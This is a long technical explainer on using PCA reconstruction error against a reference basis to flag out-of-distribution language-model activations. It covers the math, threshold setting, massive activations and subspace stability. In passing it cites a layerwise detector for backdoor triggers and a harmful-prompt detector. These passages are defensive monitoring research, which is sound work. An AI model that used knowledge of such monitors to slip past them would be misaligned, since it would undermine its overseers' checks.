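# Reconstruction error against a reference basis as an out-of-distribution test for language-model activations

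## What does it mean for an activation to lie outside a reference subspace?

Reconstruction error against a reference basis measures how unfamiliar a language model's internal state is on a given input. An engineer runs ordinary text through the model, records the vectors of numbers that arise inside it, and computes a limited set of directions along which those vectors mostly vary. For a new input, the engineer checks how much of its vector those directions account for and uses the remainder as the score. The method belongs to out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the branch of machine learning that spots inputs from a different source than a stated reference. It requires no labelled examples of bad inputs and no change to the model.

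### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the current vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. This use of "residual" is unrelated to the residual of a projection, which is the part of a vector that the projection leaves over.

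An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, index it by layer and token position, so a 100-token prompt in a 30-layer model yields 3,000 activations. The model's design fixes the length of each vector. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026), which uses such vectors to decide whether a model should start answering, reports that the next-to-last layer of Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, has 2,560 numbers per token.

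Each activation is a point in a space of 2,560 dimensions. Activations from ordinary text may not fill that space evenly. If they cluster near a flat slice through it, as points scattered over a tabletop lie near a plane in a room, then a new point's distance from the slice gives some indication of whether it resembles the old ones.

### The projection and what it leaves over

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to find the reference subspace. The first step is to subtract the mean of the reference activations from each of them, which centers them at zero. PCA then finds the k perpendicular, unit-length directions that minimize the average squared distance between each centered activation and the closest point in the subspace those directions span. These are also the directions along which the activations vary most.

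Choosing directions to capture the most variance gives the same subspace as choosing them to minimise the reconstruction error. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of a centred activation equals the squared length of the part inside the subspace plus that of the part outside it. The average total depends only on the data, so directions that capture more of it leave less outside. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which studies image classifiers, starts from minimising the error, the natural description for a novelty test.

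The principal directions are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. Suppose a three-dimensional cloud of points has variances of 9, 4 and 1 along these directions. Keeping the first two leaves an average squared error of 1 out of a total variance of 14, so they explain about 93% of the variance.

Let U be the matrix whose k columns are the chosen directions, and let μ be the mean of the reference activations. For a new activation a, the computation is as follows.

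- Centre it: x = a − μ.
- Project it onto the reference basis: x̂ = UUᵀx.
- Take what remains, the projection residual: r = x − x̂ = (I − UUᵀ)x.
- Square its length to get the reconstruction error: E = ‖r‖².
- Divide by the squared length of the centred activation to get the relative reconstruction error: E_rel = ‖r‖² / ‖x‖².

The mean in the first step comes from the reference corpus and stays fixed. Shen and colleagues freeze theirs at test time because an input's score would otherwise depend on the other inputs in its batch.

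A three-dimensional example shows how the two scores differ. Let the reference mean be zero and let the basis span the first two axes, so that the residual contains only the third coordinate. The point (3, 4, 5) has the residual (0, 0, 5) and a reconstruction error of 25. Its squared length is 9 + 16 + 25 = 50, so its relative error is 25/50 = 0.5. The point (30, 40, 5) has the same residual and reconstruction error, but its squared length is 2,525, so its relative error is about 0.01.

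The two points have the same absolute error, but the basis accounts for 99% of the second point's squared length and only half of the first's, so the first looks less familiar on relative error. Both measures have drawbacks. Absolute error grows with the overall size of the vector, so doubling (3, 4, 5) to (6, 8, 10) quadruples the error to 100 although the direction is the same. Relative error doesn't change with this scaling, because it is the squared sine of the angle between the vector and the slice (45 degrees for the first point, under 6 for the second). However, a large familiar component can hide an unusual one of fixed size. Shen and colleagues scale every vector to length one before they centre it, which also removes differences in magnitude but does not give the same number as E_rel.

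Strictly speaking, nearly every activation lies outside the reference subspace, including most of those used to compute it. "Outside" is therefore a matter of degree, and interpreting an activation's error requires knowing which values are typical. If the rank k equals the full dimension d, the basis spans the whole space and every error is zero. For a vector pointing in a completely random direction, the expected relative error is 1 − k/d, which is 0.9 for 256 directions out of 2,560. Familiar activations should have errors well below this value, and how far below depends on the layer, k and the reference text.

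### Three meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Unlike "outside the reference subspace", which is precise, "out-of-distribution" has no precise meaning until someone names the distribution. People who use the term about language models mean at least three different things by it.

"Out-of-distribution" traditionally means *unlike the data the model trained on*. Shaheen and Mendelson note that web-scale training has blurred this boundary, since a corpus that broad contains a little of nearly everything. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem with a small, controlled experiment. The experimenters train a character-level model from scratch on simple stories that another model wrote and that should contain no typos. They then insert a typo into a chosen percentage of the words. These typos are new to that model, though they would be familiar to a commercial chatbot.

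For models that handle both images and text, *OODBench* (2026) directly measures how much the training corpora of open models overlap with a set of test images. It estimates, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of such models overlap with the set by no more than 5%. This check requires an open corpus, so the conclusion extends to closed models only by analogy.

A second meaning is *unlike the reference corpus*, whatever the engineer chose to put in it. A result from *Compression is Routing* (2025) shows how much hangs on that choice. A compressor that had learned only from computer code rebuilt 99.47% of tokens in fresh code, 47.76% in Wikipedia text and 0.57% in random tokens. Wikipedia is about as ordinary as text gets. It counts as half-foreign here purely because the reference was code. (The compressor is a neural network that rebuilds tokens, so the percentages do not transfer to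 a linear basis on activations. The dependence on the reference does.)

The remaining meaning is *outside the task the model was there to do*. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a news summariser that receives a cooking recipe, which is ordinary input for a general-purpose model but out of scope for the summariser. Shaheen and Mendelson consider a company that runs several specialised agents and wants to send each request to the right one or reject it. *SCOPE* (2026), also about services that should turn some requests away, separates a change in what the user wants from a change in how the request is worded. Either can change without the other, so a legitimate banking question in heavy slang may look strange, and a forbidden request in standard banking prose may look normal.

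Reconstruction error directly measures only one of the three, distance from the reference corpus, and it captures only part of that distance. In the earlier example, the point (30, 40, 0) could lie far beyond anything in the reference text and still have zero error, because it differs from that text only along directions the basis already contains. This is called in-span novelty.

Each of the other two meanings requires an extra assumption. The score can only tell us about pretraining data if the reference corpus is a fair sample of that data, and few people outside the developer could draw one. It can only tell us about the task if the engineer fills the reference with in-scope requests and out-of-scope requests push activations in new directions. Sometimes out-of-scope requests cannot do this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that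 the task rule, the tool interface or the safety policy can still change after broad pretraining. If the policy changes and the prompt does not mention it, the model receives the same tokens as before and computes the same activations, so no score that depends on activations alone can detect the change.

### False alarms and AUROC

A score becomes a test once someone sets a threshold and flags everything above it. The false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that the test flags. An engineer who wants a rate of roughly 5% can score familiar inputs that were not used to fit the basis and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores.

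Comparing two scores at a single threshold can mislead, so researchers mostly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area under it is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random familiar one. For example, if three familiar inputs score 1, 2 and 3 and two OOD inputs score 2.5 and 4, the OOD input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score with no information gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the OOD inputs tend to look *more* familiar than the familiar ones. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists AUROC for OOD detection alongside the false-positive rate at a fixed detection rate.

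A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many of the cases it is meant to flag. In *MouldIt*, Ayad (2026) simulated the pressure curves of an injection-moulding machine and tested several detectors on types of fault absent from their training data. A PCA detector reached an AUROC of 0.921, but with its threshold set for 5% false alarms on the known cases, it caught only 73.5% of the unknown faults. Whether an AUROC just above 0.9 is good enough depends on how harmful a miss is and how many alarms someone can investigate.

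### From factory control charts to neural networks

The idea is much older than language models. SAS's *The MVPMODEL Procedure*, a software manual, credits PCA to Karl Pearson in 1901 and its later development to Harold Hotelling in 1933. SAS lists Pearson's paper as *On Lines and Planes of Closest Fit to Systems of Points in Space*, and "closest fit" more or less refers to the leftover distance.

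The use of that distance as an alarm comes from industrial quality control. In *Control Procedures for Residuals Associated with Principal Component Analysis* (1979), Jackson and Mudholkar proposed statistical tests on the part of an observation that a reduced set of components doesn't capture, one for single observations and another for groups. They assumed a known covariance matrix. That is reasonable for a production line with a long record of normal operation, but much less so for a language model, where the engineer has to estimate the matrix from the reference text.

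By the 1990s engineers were using two charts together, as MacGregor and Kourti (1995) describe in *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes*. One chart plots Hotelling's T², which is the sum of a new observation's squared coordinates along the retained components, each divided by that component's usual variance. T² is a form of Mahalanobis distance, and it detects unusually large movement within the plane defined by those components. The other chart plots the squared prediction error, also known as Q, which is the squared perpendicular distance from the plane and the same quantity as reconstruction error. MacGregor and Kourti regard T² as insufficient on its own because a new kind of event moves the observation off the plane, and T² doesn't measure that distance.

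In the three-dimensional example, suppose the reference points have a standard deviation of 5 along each of the first two axes. Then (3, 4, 5) has a T² of 1 and a Q of 25, while (30, 40, 5) has a T² of 100 and the same Q. An operator who checked only Q would miss that the second point is ten times further along the first two axes. The point (3, 4, 50) has a T² of 1 and a Q of 2,500, so an operator who checked only T² would accept it as normal. Westerhuis and Smilde (2000) describe the same two charts for chemical batches and credit the limits for Q partly to Jackson and Mudholkar. Ayad's PCA detector of 2026 still uses both measures, scaling each and taking the larger as its final score.

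Turk and Pentland (1991) used the same quantity for face recognition in *Eigenfaces for Recognition*. They treated a 256-by-256 photograph as a point in 65,536 dimensions and ran PCA on a set of face images. With 16 training faces, they often kept only seven directions, which they called eigenfaces, and they called the span of these directions "face space". Their system identified a person by where the image projected within face space. Because many images that look nothing like a face project onto the same position, they also checked the image's squared distance from face space. If an image projects near a known person's position but lies far from face space, the system can reject it as a false match.

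The distances were 29.8 and 58.5 for two pictures of faces, and 5,217.4 for a picture that was not a face. Both faces came from the training set, so the gap somewhat overstates how well the method works.

Researchers later applied the same method to neural networks, using a network's internal features in place of pixels. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo, 2020) fitted PCA to the layers of image classifiers and used both a likelihood inside the subspace and the reconstruction error outside it. It used both because, as in the chemical plant, an OOD feature can project to a point close to the familiar ones. These are historical results on small image networks, but one shows how much reconstruction error's performance can depend on the layer. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs,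 with pictures of house numbers as the OOD inputs, reconstruction error gave an AUROC of 0.967 at the outermost of three layers, 0.772 at the deepest and 0.485, slightly worse than chance, at the one between.

Part of the explanation may be how many directions each layer left outside the basis. At the outermost layer, 29 of 512 directions captured 99.5% of the variance, while the middle layer needed 239 of 256, leaving only 17 in which anything unfamiliar could show up. This is a guess, since Ndiour and colleagues tuned the retained variance separately for their experiments, and with a different set of OOD images the deepest layer did as well as the outermost despite having few directions left over.

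Later work on images has mostly extended the reconstruction-error score. Shen and colleagues fit a second subspace to a collection of known outliers, retrain the network together with both subspaces, and compare the two reconstruction errors. As *AP-OOD* observes, many existing detectors assume a classifier with a fixed list of labels, which a language model that generates text one token at a time usually lacks. Computing a reconstruction error takes only activations and a basis, so the original procedure can be applied to a text generator unchanged.

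## How is the test built for a real language model?

An engineer builds the test by running a collection of familiar texts through the model once and doing some linear algebra on the resulting activations. The formulas are the same as in the three-dimensional examples, but a real model requires choices that those examples didn't, such as which of a text's hundreds of activations to score. The procedure has eight steps.

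1. Collect a reference corpus and split its texts at random into three parts: one to fit the basis, one to try out settings, and one of n texts to set the threshold.
2. Pick a layer and a token position. Run every text through the model in the format that real inputs will have, and save the chosen activations.
3. Find the few tokens whose activations are enormously longer than the rest. Drop them, or rescale every activation to length one.
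4. Compute the mean μ of the fitting activations and subtract it from every activation in all three parts.
5. Compute the d × d covariance matrix of the centred fitting activations. Keep the eigenvectors with the k largest eigenvalues as the columns of U.
6. Score a centred activation x by its reconstruction error, E = ‖x‖² − ‖Uᵀx‖². For the relative error, divide E by ‖x‖².
7. Score the n threshold texts, with a single number for each text.
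8. For a new input, count how many of those n scores are at least as large as its own. Compute p = (1 + count) / (n + 1), and flag the input if p is no larger than the false-alarm rate the engineer has chosen.

The formula in step 6 is Pythagoras' theorem again, and it saves computing the residual itself.

### The reference corpus

The choice of corpus also fixes details that have little to do with content, such as passage length. For *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained sparse autoencoders, which are learned dictionaries that rebuild an activation from a few entries, on five million activations from Wikipedia text. They cut each passage at 128 tokens and left out the padding that brings the passages in a batch to equal length. A basis fitted to the same activations would describe short encyclopedia passages. Nearly all chat messages would differ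 from those passages in length, tone and formatting, and a high score could reflect any of these differences. For a chatbot, a corpus of ordinary requests in the chatbot's own format makes more sense.

Widening the corpus to include source code and ten more languages stops the test from flagging them, but the basis then also covers directions in which the test could have detected something else.

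Fitting and threshold-setting need separate texts because PCA picks the directions that best reconstruct the fitting activations, so errors on those activations tend to be lower than on new texts. Suppose 500 texts contribute one activation each and k is 512. After centring, 500 points span at most 499 dimensions, so the basis reconstructs all of them perfectly. A threshold based on those errors would be zero, and the test would flag practically every new input. The gap in error between fitted and new texts narrows as the corpus grows, and the question of saturation is how large the corpus has to be.

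The split should also be by text, not by token. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) measured how similar a model's activations are at two positions in the same text. In Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, the similarity fell as the positions got farther apart, but more slowly in deeper layers. Two tokens from one article are therefore not independent samples. If one lands in the fitting part and the other in the threshold part, the second will have a lower reconstruction error than a token from a new article would, and the threshold will be too low.

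### Which layer, and which token?

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, compared layers on 32 tasks that use activations as summaries of a text's meaning, such as clustering and retrieval. Performance peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the model, where it was 10–20% higher than in the early and late layers. This is a reason to try the middle layers first when testing for unusual content, although sorting texts by topic is a different task from detecting a text that belongs to no known topic.

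The best layer also depends on the model. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for detecting backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The signal was strongest in the middle layers of Llama-3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma-2, so the method scores every layer and combines the results. Without examples of what the test should catch, an engineer can't know the right layer in advance, so combining several is safer. An engineer who does have examples and uses them to pick the layer has to compute the AUROC on different examples, or it will be too high.

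Many detectors use only the activation at the prompt's last token. Each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last can reflect the whole prompt. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* uses that position, and so does *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), which describes a detector for harmful prompts fitted to safe prompts alone. But the activation also depends on the last token itself, so a prompt that ends in a question mark may look different from one that ends in a full stop merely because of the punctuation. Chat formats mostly remove this problem because they tend to end every prompt with the same marker.

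Averaging activations over all tokens makes the choice of final token nearly irrelevant, but it dilutes any signal confined to a few tokens. If five tokens out of 500 are unusual, the average moves by only 1% of their typical displacement.

Scoring every token shows which parts of a text are unusual, but it also creates more chances for false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate per token, a familiar text of 100 tokens would set off at least one alarm 99.4% of the time if its tokens were independent. They aren't, so the real figure is lower, but still too high to be useful. Reducing each text to one number, such as its highest or average token score, and setting the threshold on that number solves this problem. The highest score tends to rise with length because a longer text has more chances to produce an odd token, so the texts used to set the threshold should be about as long as the real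 inputs.

The basis has to be fitted to the same kind of vector that the test scores. Activations averaged over tokens vary much less than single-token activations, so many directions in a basis fitted to single tokens capture variation that the averages don't have.

### Massive activations

If step 3 is skipped, the basis will often be nearly worthless, because a few entries in an activation can be vastly larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, using models that are now several generations old. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the median entry of an activation had a size of 0.2, while the largest reached 2,622. They loosely defined a massive activation as an entry whose size is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. (They use "activation" for a single number in the vector.) In LLaMA2-7B these entries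 appeared in two fixed dimensions and at no more than two tokens of a text, the first token and the first full stop or line break.

Newer models also have these huge activations. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced them in Qwen3-4B to one early layer. The first token's activation is of ordinary size before this layer and much larger than the other tokens' activations after it, by factors of hundreds or even thousands in the models they examined. From then on, it points in almost the same direction whatever the text is about. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, call the affected tokens spike tokens. They found that one or two early blocks add the huge values and a few late blocks cancel them. In Llama 2 7B (32 layers), the values appear in layer 2 and vanish in layer 31. In Qwen3 8B (36 layers), they last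 from layer 7 to the final two layers. The middle layers, which looked best for catching unusual content, lie entirely inside these ranges.

The model seems to depend on these values being constant. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set them to zero, LLaMA2-7B lost its ability to predict text. When they set them to their average over many texts, it predicted as well as before. A value that hardly changes between texts carries little information about the text, so an engineer can leave spike tokens out of a novelty test's scoring and lose very little, as long as the model itself keeps them.

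#### How they capture the basis

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that a single very long vector makes one direction dominate. Their result applies to a matrix whose rows are the uncentred activations of a text. M is the squared length of the first token's activation, and R is the sum of the squared lengths of the others. The direction that captures the most squared length accounts for at least (M + αR) / (M + R) of the total, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other activations line up with the first.

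If a text has 100 tokens, and the first activation has length 100 (modest for these models) while the other 99 have length 1, then M is 10,000 and R is 99. Even if no other activation lines up with the first at all, so that α is 0, one direction accounts for 10,000 / 10,099, or 99%, of the total squared length.

Centring the activations barely helps. One token in 100 has a coordinate of 100 along the long direction and the rest have roughly 0, so the variance along it is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99. All the ordinary variation together contributes about 1, so the long direction still accounts for 99% of the total variance.

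Real models come close to this. Delisle and Tan measured ten of them and found that the first principal direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layer.

A common rule for choosing k, the number of directions in the basis, is to keep enough to explain, say, 99.5% of the variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B the first direction alone explains 99.9%, so the rule would stop at k = 1 and leave nearly all the structure of ordinary text outside the basis. The explained variance would not reveal this problem, because it would still be very high. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for the same model explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first direction unexplained.

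A single long vector distorts relative error even on ordinary tokens. In the 100-token example, it pulls the mean one unit towards itself. Centring therefore gives every ordinary activation a component of length 1 along the long vector's direction, as large as the activation was before centring, and the basis contains that direction. As a result, an activation whose own content lies entirely outside the basis gets a relative error of 0.5 instead of 1.

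Absolute error has the opposite problem, because the spike tokens dominate it. If a vector 1,000 times longer than usual lies one degree off the basis, its residual is about 17 times as long as an ordinary activation. An average error over all tokens would mostly reflect a few tokens that hold almost no information about the text.

#### Dropping or shrinking them

The simplest fix is to drop the first token of every text. Delisle and Tan found that this cut the first direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. The share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B because that model also has spike tokens elsewhere. Sun, Chen and colleagues had already found that the spikes' positions differ among older models. They appear only at the first token in GPT-2, at the first token and the first full stop or line break in LLaMA2-7B, and also at commas and words like "and" and "of" in Mixtral-8x7B.

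Filtering by length can remove spikes even when their positions are unknown. Delisle and Tan tried it on Qwen Scope, a published set of dictionaries for Qwen models, and removed every activation longer than 5, 10 or 20 times the median length. Each cutoff removed about 0.8% of the activations, so there seems to be a wide gap in length between ordinary vectors and spikes, and the exact cutoff hardly matters. Before filtering, the unexplained share of variance outside the first direction was 92 to 220 times the headline figure. After filtering, the ratio was about 1.03.

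The third repair is to scale each activation to length one before centring. A spike token then counts as much as any other token, and in the 100-token example its share of the variance falls from 99% to about 1%. Delisle and Tan measured the same ratio for a GPT-2 dictionary from OpenAI and got 10.9 on raw activations and 1.03 on scaled ones. Scaling is the easiest repair to apply consistently because it keeps every token, but the test can no longer detect unusually long or short activations.

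An engineer has to apply whichever repair they pick to both the reference texts and new inputs. If the basis comes from filtered activations but the inputs aren't filtered, each spike token will have a very large error, and the test will flag every text that contains one.

Some versions of this mistake are easy to miss. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B puts its massive values at the first full stop if the text begins directly, but at the start if a special beginning-of-text marker comes first. An engineer who fits the basis with the marker and scores inputs without it will find spikes where the reference had none. Scoring the last token can also cause problems in LLaMA2-7B, where the first full stop is a spike token. A one-sentence prompt ends in its first full stop but a two-sentence prompt doesn't, so the two could get wildly different scores because of punctuation.

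Averaging over tokens shrinks the first-token spike but doesn't remove it. If the first token's activation has norm 100, it adds a component of norm 10 to the average of a 10-token text and one of norm 0.1 to the average of a 1,000-token text. If the reference texts are all about the same length, this component is nearly the same in each of them and becomes part of the reference mean. A much shorter input is then far from the basis just because it is short.

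A quick check for all this is to divide the largest eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues after step 5. If one direction still holds most of the variance, there are probably spike tokens left. Using the final layer is a way to avoid them, since the late blocks have cancelled most of the huge values by then, but it means giving up the middle layers. In Pythia-1.4B, a small research model, Delisle and Tan found that the first direction held 93–94% of the variance at an early and a middle layer but only 11% at the last.

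### Scaling and the number of directions

Besides scaling whole activations to length one, an engineer can scale each of the d entries separately. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* does this to the change from one layer to the next, subtracting each entry's usual value and dividing by its usual spread. The argument for this is that the clearest anomalies appear in entries that hardly vary on clean text. If an entry usually varies by 0.1, a shift of 0.5 is five times its normal spread, but in raw units that shift is small compared with the normal variation of an entry that varies by 10. The method has no projection step, but the same scaling can be applied before PCA. The basis then reflects which entries vary together rather than which entries are large. If an entry has a tiny spread estimated from too few texts, noise in that entry can cause false alarms.

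Minimizing reconstruction error on held-out text is a bad way to choose k, the number of directions in the basis. Adding a direction never raises the error of an activation, familiar or not, so this method leads to k = d, where every activation has zero error and the test detects nothing.

A small k leaves much of the ordinary variation in the residual, where it can hide an unusual component, while a large k adds rare directions to the basis, including some along which an unfamiliar input might have stood out. Choosing k to reach a target for explained variance is a reasonable compromise once the spikes are gone. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) scaled activations from six open models to length one, centred them, and found that 30 of about 5,000 directions covered between 40% and 90% of the variability. Those activations came from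 all layers at once, on prompts that teach a task by example, so one layer on varied text may need more directions. At k = 512 and d = 4,096, seven eighths of the dimensions remain outside the basis.

The alternative is to collect some unfamiliar texts and pick the k that best separates them from familiar ones. This tunes the test to the kind of unfamiliarity in the collection and gives up the advantage of not needing unfamiliar examples. Either way, the engineer should choose k using the second part of the corpus. If the engineer tries many values on the threshold texts and keeps the one that makes their scores look best, those scores will no longer fairly represent the scores of new inputs.

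### The threshold

Unlike the limits on the old control charts, a threshold based on ranks doesn't require knowing the covariance matrix. If the n threshold texts and one new familiar text all come from the same source, in no particular order, the new text's score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it ranks among the top m is therefore m/(n + 1).

The p in step 8 is the new score's rank, counting from the highest, divided by n + 1. If the engineer flags an input whenever p is at most 5%, familiar inputs will be flagged at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution of the scores. Ties raise p, so they can only make the test flag fewer inputs.

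With 200 threshold texts, a 5% limit means flagging an input if at most nine of them score at least as high. The false-alarm rate is then 10/201, just under 5%. The strictest rule flags only inputs that score higher than all 200, which gives p = 1/201, so 200 texts can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 0.5%. On a service with a million requests a day, that rate means about 5,000 false alarms daily. Guaranteeing a rate of 0.1% takes 999 texts, and 0.01% takes 9,999.

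Counting tokens instead of texts doesn't justify a smaller p-value. The ranking argument is valid only if every ordering of the scores is equally likely, and this fails for tokens because those from the same text resemble one another. Two hundred texts of 100 tokens each therefore don't support a p-value of 1/20,001, even though they provide 20,000 scores.

The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of threshold texts the engineer could have drawn. With sets of 200 texts and a target of 5%, the true rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, and larger sets reduce this spread. At the strictest setting, a set of 200 has roughly a one in twenty chance of giving a true rate above 1.5%, three times the nominal figure.

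When texts are scarce, the engineer can leave out one text at a time, fit to the others and score the one left out, as *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* does to set its threshold. This uses every text for both fitting and scoring, but the exact ranking argument no longer applies because each score comes from a slightly different fit.

All of this assumes that new familiar inputs resemble the threshold texts. That assumption fails when ordinary use changes, for example when customers start asking about a newly launched product. Their questions are legitimate, but the threshold texts contain none of them, so the false-alarm rate can rise far above 5% with no change to the test. An engineer can notice this by tracking the share of flagged inputs over time, and can fix it with fresh texts. A p-value of 0.01 means that about 1% of familiar inputs would score this high, not that the input has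 a 1% chance of being familiar. It doesn't measure how many unfamiliar inputs would score this high.

### What it costs to run

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and activations of length 4,096. With 512 directions, computing Uᵀx takes 4,096 × 512, or about 2.1 million, multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition each). The two squared lengths in step 6 add fewer than 5,000. Computing the residual explicitly would double the work, because it also requires multiplying Uᵀx by U.

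A model of this kind uses nearly every one of its 8 billion parameters in one multiply-add per token, so processing a token takes about 8 billion multiply-adds, not counting attention to earlier tokens. Scoring one activation adds about 0.03% to that. Scoring every token at all 32 layers would add 67 million multiply-adds per token, which is still under 1%. A detector that scores only the last token of each prompt adds a negligible amount of computation.

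Fitting the basis also takes little compute. Computing a covariance matrix from 50,000 activations takes about 0.8 trillion multiply-adds, about as many as the model uses to process 100 tokens. Running the model over the reference texts takes far more. The basis for each layer has 2.1 million numbers and takes up about 8 megabytes, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the model.

Numerical precision needs more care than speed. Engineers often run models in a 16-bit number format that can't represent values above about 65,500, and *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes how activations in Gemma-3 exceeded that limit and turned into infinities. Squared lengths exceed it much sooner, since 256 squared is already too large. The shortcut in step 6 also subtracts two numbers that can be very large and nearly equal. The largest entry in LLaMA2-7B has a square of almost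 7 million, and in 32-bit arithmetic neighbouring numbers of that size are 0.5 apart, so a reconstruction error smaller than that can disappear in the subtraction or come out negative. Delisle and Tan computed their first principal direction in 64-bit arithmetic, and the score can be computed the same way without too much extra computation.

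## When does the basis saturate, and does it leave anything outside?

The natural point to stop collecting reference text is when the basis saturates, which can mean three things: the error on held-out reference text has stopped falling, the subspace has stopped rotating as new text is added, or the reference activations span the whole space.

Spanning the full activation space and finding a stable subspace require very different amounts of data. A single text of 5,000 tokens can span all 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, while tens of millions of activations may be too few to stabilize a 512-dimensional subspace. Held-out error is the only sensible criterion for deciding when to stop collecting activations.

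### Why the error has to come from held-out text

*Non-asymptotic upper bounds for the reconstruction error of PCA* (Reiss and Wahl, 2016) distinguishes two averages that are easy to confuse. The empirical reconstruction error is the average error over the activations the engineer used to fit the basis. The population reconstruction error is the average error over everything the same source could produce, which the engineer can estimate from held-out text.

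The empirical error can be far too low even when the sample is larger than k. Suppose the activations have no structure, so that each of 4,096 directions carries the same variance. Any basis of 512 directions then leaves 87.5% of the variance outside. But a sample of 1,000 centred activations spans at most 999 dimensions, and PCA picks the 512 directions that capture the most of the sample's squared length. These capture at least 512/999 of it, or 51%, so the empirical error is below 49% although the true error is 87.5%.

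As the corpus grows, the empirical error tends to rise and the held-out error tends to fall. On average, the lowest error that any k directions could achieve lies between them. The held-out error is above it because no basis can do better than the best one, and the empirical error is below it because PCA fits the sample. The gap between the two curves is a rough upper limit on how much additional text could reduce the held-out error. Once the curves nearly meet, there is no reason to collect more.

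Reiss and Wahl call the gap between the held-out error and the best possible error the excess risk. For independent, normally distributed data, one of their simpler bounds limits its expected value to 2√k · T/√n, where T is the total variance and n is the number of activations. With k = 512, the expected excess is at most 1% of the variance once n reaches about 20 million. With 10,000 activations, the bound is 45% of the variance, which is too loose to guarantee much.

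The true excess can be much smaller than the bound. In the example without structure, it is exactly zero because every basis is equally good. The figures still matter for tests that score only a prompt's last token, because each prompt then supplies one activation and few engineers have 20 million prompts. Engineers can measure the held-out error directly, and if it is well above the empirical error, reducing k is an easy way to narrow the gap.

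### A subspace can keep turning after the error has settled

How far a subspace fitted to a sample can lie from the true one depends on two quantities. One is the error in the estimated covariance matrix. The other is the eigengap, the drop in variance from the last direction the basis keeps to the first one it leaves out. Davis and Kahan proved the classic result in 1970. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, restated it so that the gap comes from the true covariance matrix alone. For the top k directions it reads

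‖sin Θ‖ ≤ 2√k · ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁).

The left side contains the k principal angles between the two subspaces, which measure how far one is rotated from the other. The norm is the square root of the sum of their squared sines, so it is 0 if the subspaces coincide and √k if they are perpendicular. Σ is the true covariance matrix, Σ̂ is its estimate, and ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ is the largest error in the estimated variance along any single direction. λₖ is the k-th largest eigenvalue. The textbook *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) describes the eigengap as signal strength and the covariance error as noise, so the bound worsens as the signal-to-noise ratio falls.

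Yu and colleagues check how tight the bound is on a two-dimensional cloud with variances 3 and 1. If the sine of the angle between the estimated and true main directions is ε, the bound gives 2ε, only twice the true value.

For a language model, the problem is that the gaps between consecutive eigenvalues are small. If the activations are scaled so that their total variance is 1, the 256th eigenvalue can't exceed 1/256, because the 255 before it are at least as large. The 256 gaps between it and the 512th eigenvalue therefore average at most 0.000015. The bound is uninformative until the covariance error is below half the gap.

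That would take around 500 million independent activations if the largest eigenvalue is 3% of the total, the share that Delisle and Tan found in Llama-3.1-8B after dropping first tokens. This estimate comes from a known result, used by Reiss and Wahl, that puts the covariance error at roughly √(λ₁T/n), up to a constant factor. The real requirement may be lower, since the bound allows for the worst possible error. Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*, derive a better bound for moderate gaps, which works well when the error is uncorrelated with the matrix it disturbs.

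The average error can settle even if the subspace doesn't. Suppose three directions have variances of 9, 1.01 and 1, and the basis keeps two. The best basis leaves a variance of 1 outside. A basis that keeps the third direction instead of the second leaves 1.01, so the average error is only 1% higher even though the plane has turned by 90 degrees. The central point of Reiss and Wahl's comparison is that the excess risk stays small when the basis swaps one direction for another of nearly equal variance, however large the angle.

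The swap can greatly change the error for an individual input. An unfamiliar activation that lies entirely along the third direction has a relative error of 1 under the first basis and 0 under the second. Two engineers who fitted equally good bases to different halves of the same corpus could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether that activation is out of distribution.

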